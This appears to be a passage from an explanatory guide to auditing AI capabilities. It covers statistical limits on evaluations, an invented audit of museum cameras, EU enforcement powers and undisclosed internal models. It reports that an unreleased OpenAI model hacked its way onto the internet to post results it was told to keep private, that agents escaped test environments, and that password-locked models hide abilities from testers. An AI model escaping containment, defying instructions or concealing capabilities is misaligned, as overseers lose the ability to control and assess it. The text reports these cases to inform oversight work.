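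If there are no successes at all, the investigator can still calculate an upper limit. Let *p* be the true success rate. As with random checks of chips, the probability of no success in 100 independent trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, and the limit is the value of *p* that makes this 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%

If *n* trials produce no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of at least one success would be more than 95%.

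The trials have to be independent. If a tester gives a model ten tasks and runs each one ten times, the ten attempts at a task may all fail for the same reason. In the worst case the tester has only ten independent trials, and if all of them fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the model's success rate is 26%.

A limit of 3% may not be reassuring either. If the true success rate were 2%, someone who tried 100 times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. This is a concern for tasks such as breaking into a computer system, where failed attempts may do the attacker little harm and one success may be enough.

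The limit also applies only to that test and that elicitation method. A tester without the password could run 1,000 trials on a password-locked model, see no successes and correctly calculate a limit of 0.3%, while someone with the password succeeded most of the time. More trials of the same kind would lower the limit but would not reveal the hidden ability.

A failed test alone cannot rule out a capability, because another reasonable prompt, tool or harness might bring it out, and there are too many to try them all. Showing that the system lacks a part the capability requires would rule it out.

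The more reliably a test detects a capability, the stronger the evidence that a system that fails it lacks that capability. Testers can check a test's sensitivity by running it on a system known to have the capability. If that system also fails, the test was too hard or the harness was broken. Testers with access to the model's weights can also hide a known ability in a copy of the model and see whether their methods recover it. If the methods don't recover it, the original model's failure is very weak evidence that it lacks the capability. Even if they do, they may still miss an ability hidden in a different way.

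## Putting an audit together, from access to written findings

In this invented example, a museum has bought 12 cameras to count its visitors. A technician repairing one notices an AI accelerator inside, and the museum hires an auditor to find out whether the cameras can do more than count.

Because the museum owns the cameras, it can let the auditor open them, copy their software and record what they send over its network. The maker will answer written questions but won't share its source code or open its servers to the auditor. The auditor copies the software and settings from all 12 cameras and records their traffic for two weeks before asking the maker anything, because a remote update from the maker could erase evidence.

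### From purposes to surplus parts

The manual lists two purposes for the cameras: counting people as they enter and leave, and sending hourly totals to an online dashboard. Counting requires an image sensor, software that detects people and follows them through the doorway, and a processor fast enough to run that software. Sending the totals requires a network connection and a server.

The accelerator is useful for counting but much faster than the job requires. The detection software needs 9 billion operations per image and processes 15 images a second:

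9 × 10⁹ × 15 = 1.35 × 10¹¹ operations a second

The accelerator's data sheet gives a peak of 2 × 10¹³, so counting takes less than 1% of it. This is weak evidence of another purpose, since accelerators come in a few standard sizes and the maker may have bought whichever was cheapest.

The auditor also finds a face-matching library, which counting does not need. The library turns a picture of a face into 512 numbers, called a template, and compares them with stored templates. Before investigating further, the auditor writes down the possible explanations and what else should be true if each is right.

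| Explanation | What the auditor should also find |
|---|---|
| The library came bundled with other code | nothing calls it, and there is nowhere to store faces |
| Another product uses the same software | identical software on that product |
| The cameras leave staff out of the count | stored templates of staff, and code that subtracts matches |
| The cameras identify visitors | stored templates of other people, or matches sent elsewhere |

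The decompiled software contains a function that calls the library when a setting is on, and a database table with fields for a name, a template and the time of the last match. So the library is more than leftover code. The auditor finds no stored templates and no code that subtracts matches from the count.

The maker replies that it uses the same software in a door-entry camera that recognises registered employees. The auditor downloads that camera's software from the maker's website and finds that it is identical. This is a good explanation of why the library is there, but it doesn't make the museum's cameras any less capable of matching faces.

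### Choosing the next test

The auditor checks the setting on every camera before spending another week reading code, because the check takes an hour and could change the finding. The setting is disabled on 11 cameras and enabled on the twelfth, at the gift shop. That camera's log shows that the installer's account enabled it on the day the camera went up.

To see whether the function works, the auditor disconnects a camera from the network, turns the setting on and registers two volunteers. The volunteers and 18 other people each walk past ten times. The camera recognises the volunteers in 18 of their 20 passes and mistakes someone else for a volunteer in one of the other 180. With the setting off, it records no matches.

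The gift shop camera has no stored templates to compare faces with, but it could have been making templates of visitors and sending them to the maker. At 16 bits per number, a template is 1,024 bytes. The shop has about 800 visitors a day, so sending a template of each would take about 820 kB. The camera sent only 50 kB a day, about as much as the others, so it was not sending one for every visitor during those two weeks, though it could still have sent a few.

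The auditor has not examined the maker's server. Neumann and Singh point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that an outside auditor may see one component where someone with internal access sees several, and they recommend testing components together as well as separately. Without examining the server, the auditor can't rule out that it can turn the setting on and send the cameras a list of faces.

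### Writing the findings

The auditor writes a separate finding for each of the four claims.

| Claim | Finding in the invented audit |
|---|---|
| Present | All 12 cameras contained a face-matching library when we copied their software on 3 March. |
| Implemented | When we turned the function on in one camera, it recognised two registered volunteers in 18 of 20 passes. |
| Enabled | The function was on in the gift shop camera and off in the other 11 on 3 March. |
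| Used | We found no stored faces or records of matches. The camera keeps records for 30 days, and we could not examine the maker's server. |

This evidence doesn't support a headline saying that the museum uses face recognition on its visitors, but it would also be wrong to say that the cameras only count people. The second finding makes clear that the auditor turned the function on, so that readers don't take the test as evidence of what the museum or the maker did. The last finding is worded as "we found no" because the auditor can't establish that nobody ever used the function.

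The auditor dates the findings because a remote update could make them obsolete overnight. The audit should also include the maker's explanation and how the auditor checked it, and address separately whether the museum broke privacy law. The museum can then turn off the setting at the gift shop and ask the maker for software without the library. If the maker agrees, the auditor should check the new package.

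### What auditors can compel

A company that uses a general-purpose model through an API cannot give an auditor access to the model itself, so the auditor needs the developer's consent or legal authority. The strongest legal powers are in the EU, where the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

The AI Office can demand documents and other information from a developer. Article 92 of the AI Act also allows it to evaluate the model if the developer's answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this. Under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can request access to the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model and everything the developer's own employees can reach. Under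 Article 101, a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The steps reported so far are all requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets sent in late August. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has also launched a whistleblower tool.

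On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments, including how many incidents there had been and which took place in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. If so, even a developer that answers every question honestly will leave some incidents out.

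The AI Office may also struggle to use its powers quickly. The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the Office has about 125 staff, and that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export-control orders. The Office's powers over general-purpose models would not help with the museum's cameras, because national authorities enforce the Act for most other AI systems.

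An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large AI developers to undergo independent audits from January 2028. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, these audits will check whether a company follows its safety plan, but not whether the plan is good. A company could therefore pass even if its AI has a dangerous capability that the plan doesn't mention.

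Voluntary access could come sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. How useful this is will depend on whether the evaluators can choose which models to examine, including unreleased ones, and publish their findings without the company's approval. A developer can also withdraw voluntary access without facing a fine.

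### Models that stay inside the company

A developer that finishes a more capable model can give it only to its own staff and run it on the same chips in the same building, while the public API continues to serve the old model. Satellite images, power readings and tests of the API would then not reveal the new model.

*Under the Radar*, an analysis by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 undisclosed models at leading companies were about two months ahead of public ones. The gap can be longer for a particular model. For example, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later.

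The institute argues that US policy largely overlooks such models. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement in which the government can test powerful models for up to 30 days before a developer shares them with trusted partners. The arrangement may not cover a model that the developer never plans to share, although the order also mentions models under development. The export controls that the government briefly placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that month named those two models but not their successors.

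Outsiders sometimes learn about an internal model from what it has done. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model made headlines for its mathematical ability. Its results were evidence that the model existed but revealed little about its other abilities, as with China's unlisted supercomputers.

Two months later, OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily withdrawn the same model from internal use over safety concerns. Transformer reports that the model had been told to keep its benchmark results private, but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. By the time OpenAI disclosed the incident, at least ten weeks after it happened, the company had improved its safeguards and returned the model to internal use. Nobody could have inferred the incident from the mathematics, and OpenAI had no legal duty to withdraw the model.

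In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates spoke to Axios, but the article does not name them.

Developers almost certainly have stronger models than those they have released, since they have to train a model before they can release it. The evidence is weaker for the new claim that the gap is large. Two dozen sources are better than one, but colleagues who hear the same internal discussions are not independent witnesses. Many of them also want the companies to slow down. "Far more powerful" gives no measurement to compare with the institute's estimate of two months.

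In the replies Mills quotes, the companies do not dispute the gap. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Whether the EU can examine internal models is disputed. Article 3(63) of the AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A European Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would not apply during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. On that reading, the AI Office could investigate only after something had gone wrong. It may at least know that a model is coming, because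 under the Commission's guidance on its enforcement powers, developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

An auditor inside the company would have much better evidence than one outside it. The company's allocation logs should show which model each chip was running, so the auditor could compare them with the list of models the company had disclosed. Chips serving a model that isn't on the list would be unexplained capacity, and an inside auditor could ask to test that model.

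### How much developers should have to disclose

The America First Policy Institute proposes three ways for the US government to learn about internal models. The government could extend the voluntary testing arrangement to them, require companies to provide access, or ask for regular reports on the models' capabilities. The institute's main argument is that if a foreign government stole a model US agencies had never seen, it could attack with better tools than those protecting American infrastructure.

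Developers also have security reasons to disclose less. Every outsider with access to the weights could leak them or have their computer hacked, and a public list of a model's abilities would help thieves judge whether it was worth stealing. Details of the architecture and training methods could also help competitors.

These are good arguments against publishing everything, but weaker ones against telling a regulator in confidence. The monthly report the institute suggests, with benchmark scores and the computing power devoted to internal models, would not require anyone to hand over weights. Its accuracy would still depend on the company's honesty and on how hard the company had tried to bring out each model's abilities, so a regulator would need to check some of the results itself.

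Confidential reports may provide little oversight. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of using their models internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made these reports public, but lawmakers dropped that requirement after companies opposed it. According to Transformer, the reports now go privately to a state office where one adviser reviews them, and the law sets no minimum standard for their contents.

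The EU's rules combine deeper access with more protection. Outside experts must follow security protocols and keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission can keep trade secrets out of the documents it releases. The Commission can also order a developer to switch off logs of its evaluators' activity, so that the developer can't learn the test questions and prepare the model for them. But without those logs, the developer might find it harder to discover that somebody had copied the weights. Evaluators could reduce the risk of theft by working on the developer's premises, on computers that cannot send the weights anywhere else.
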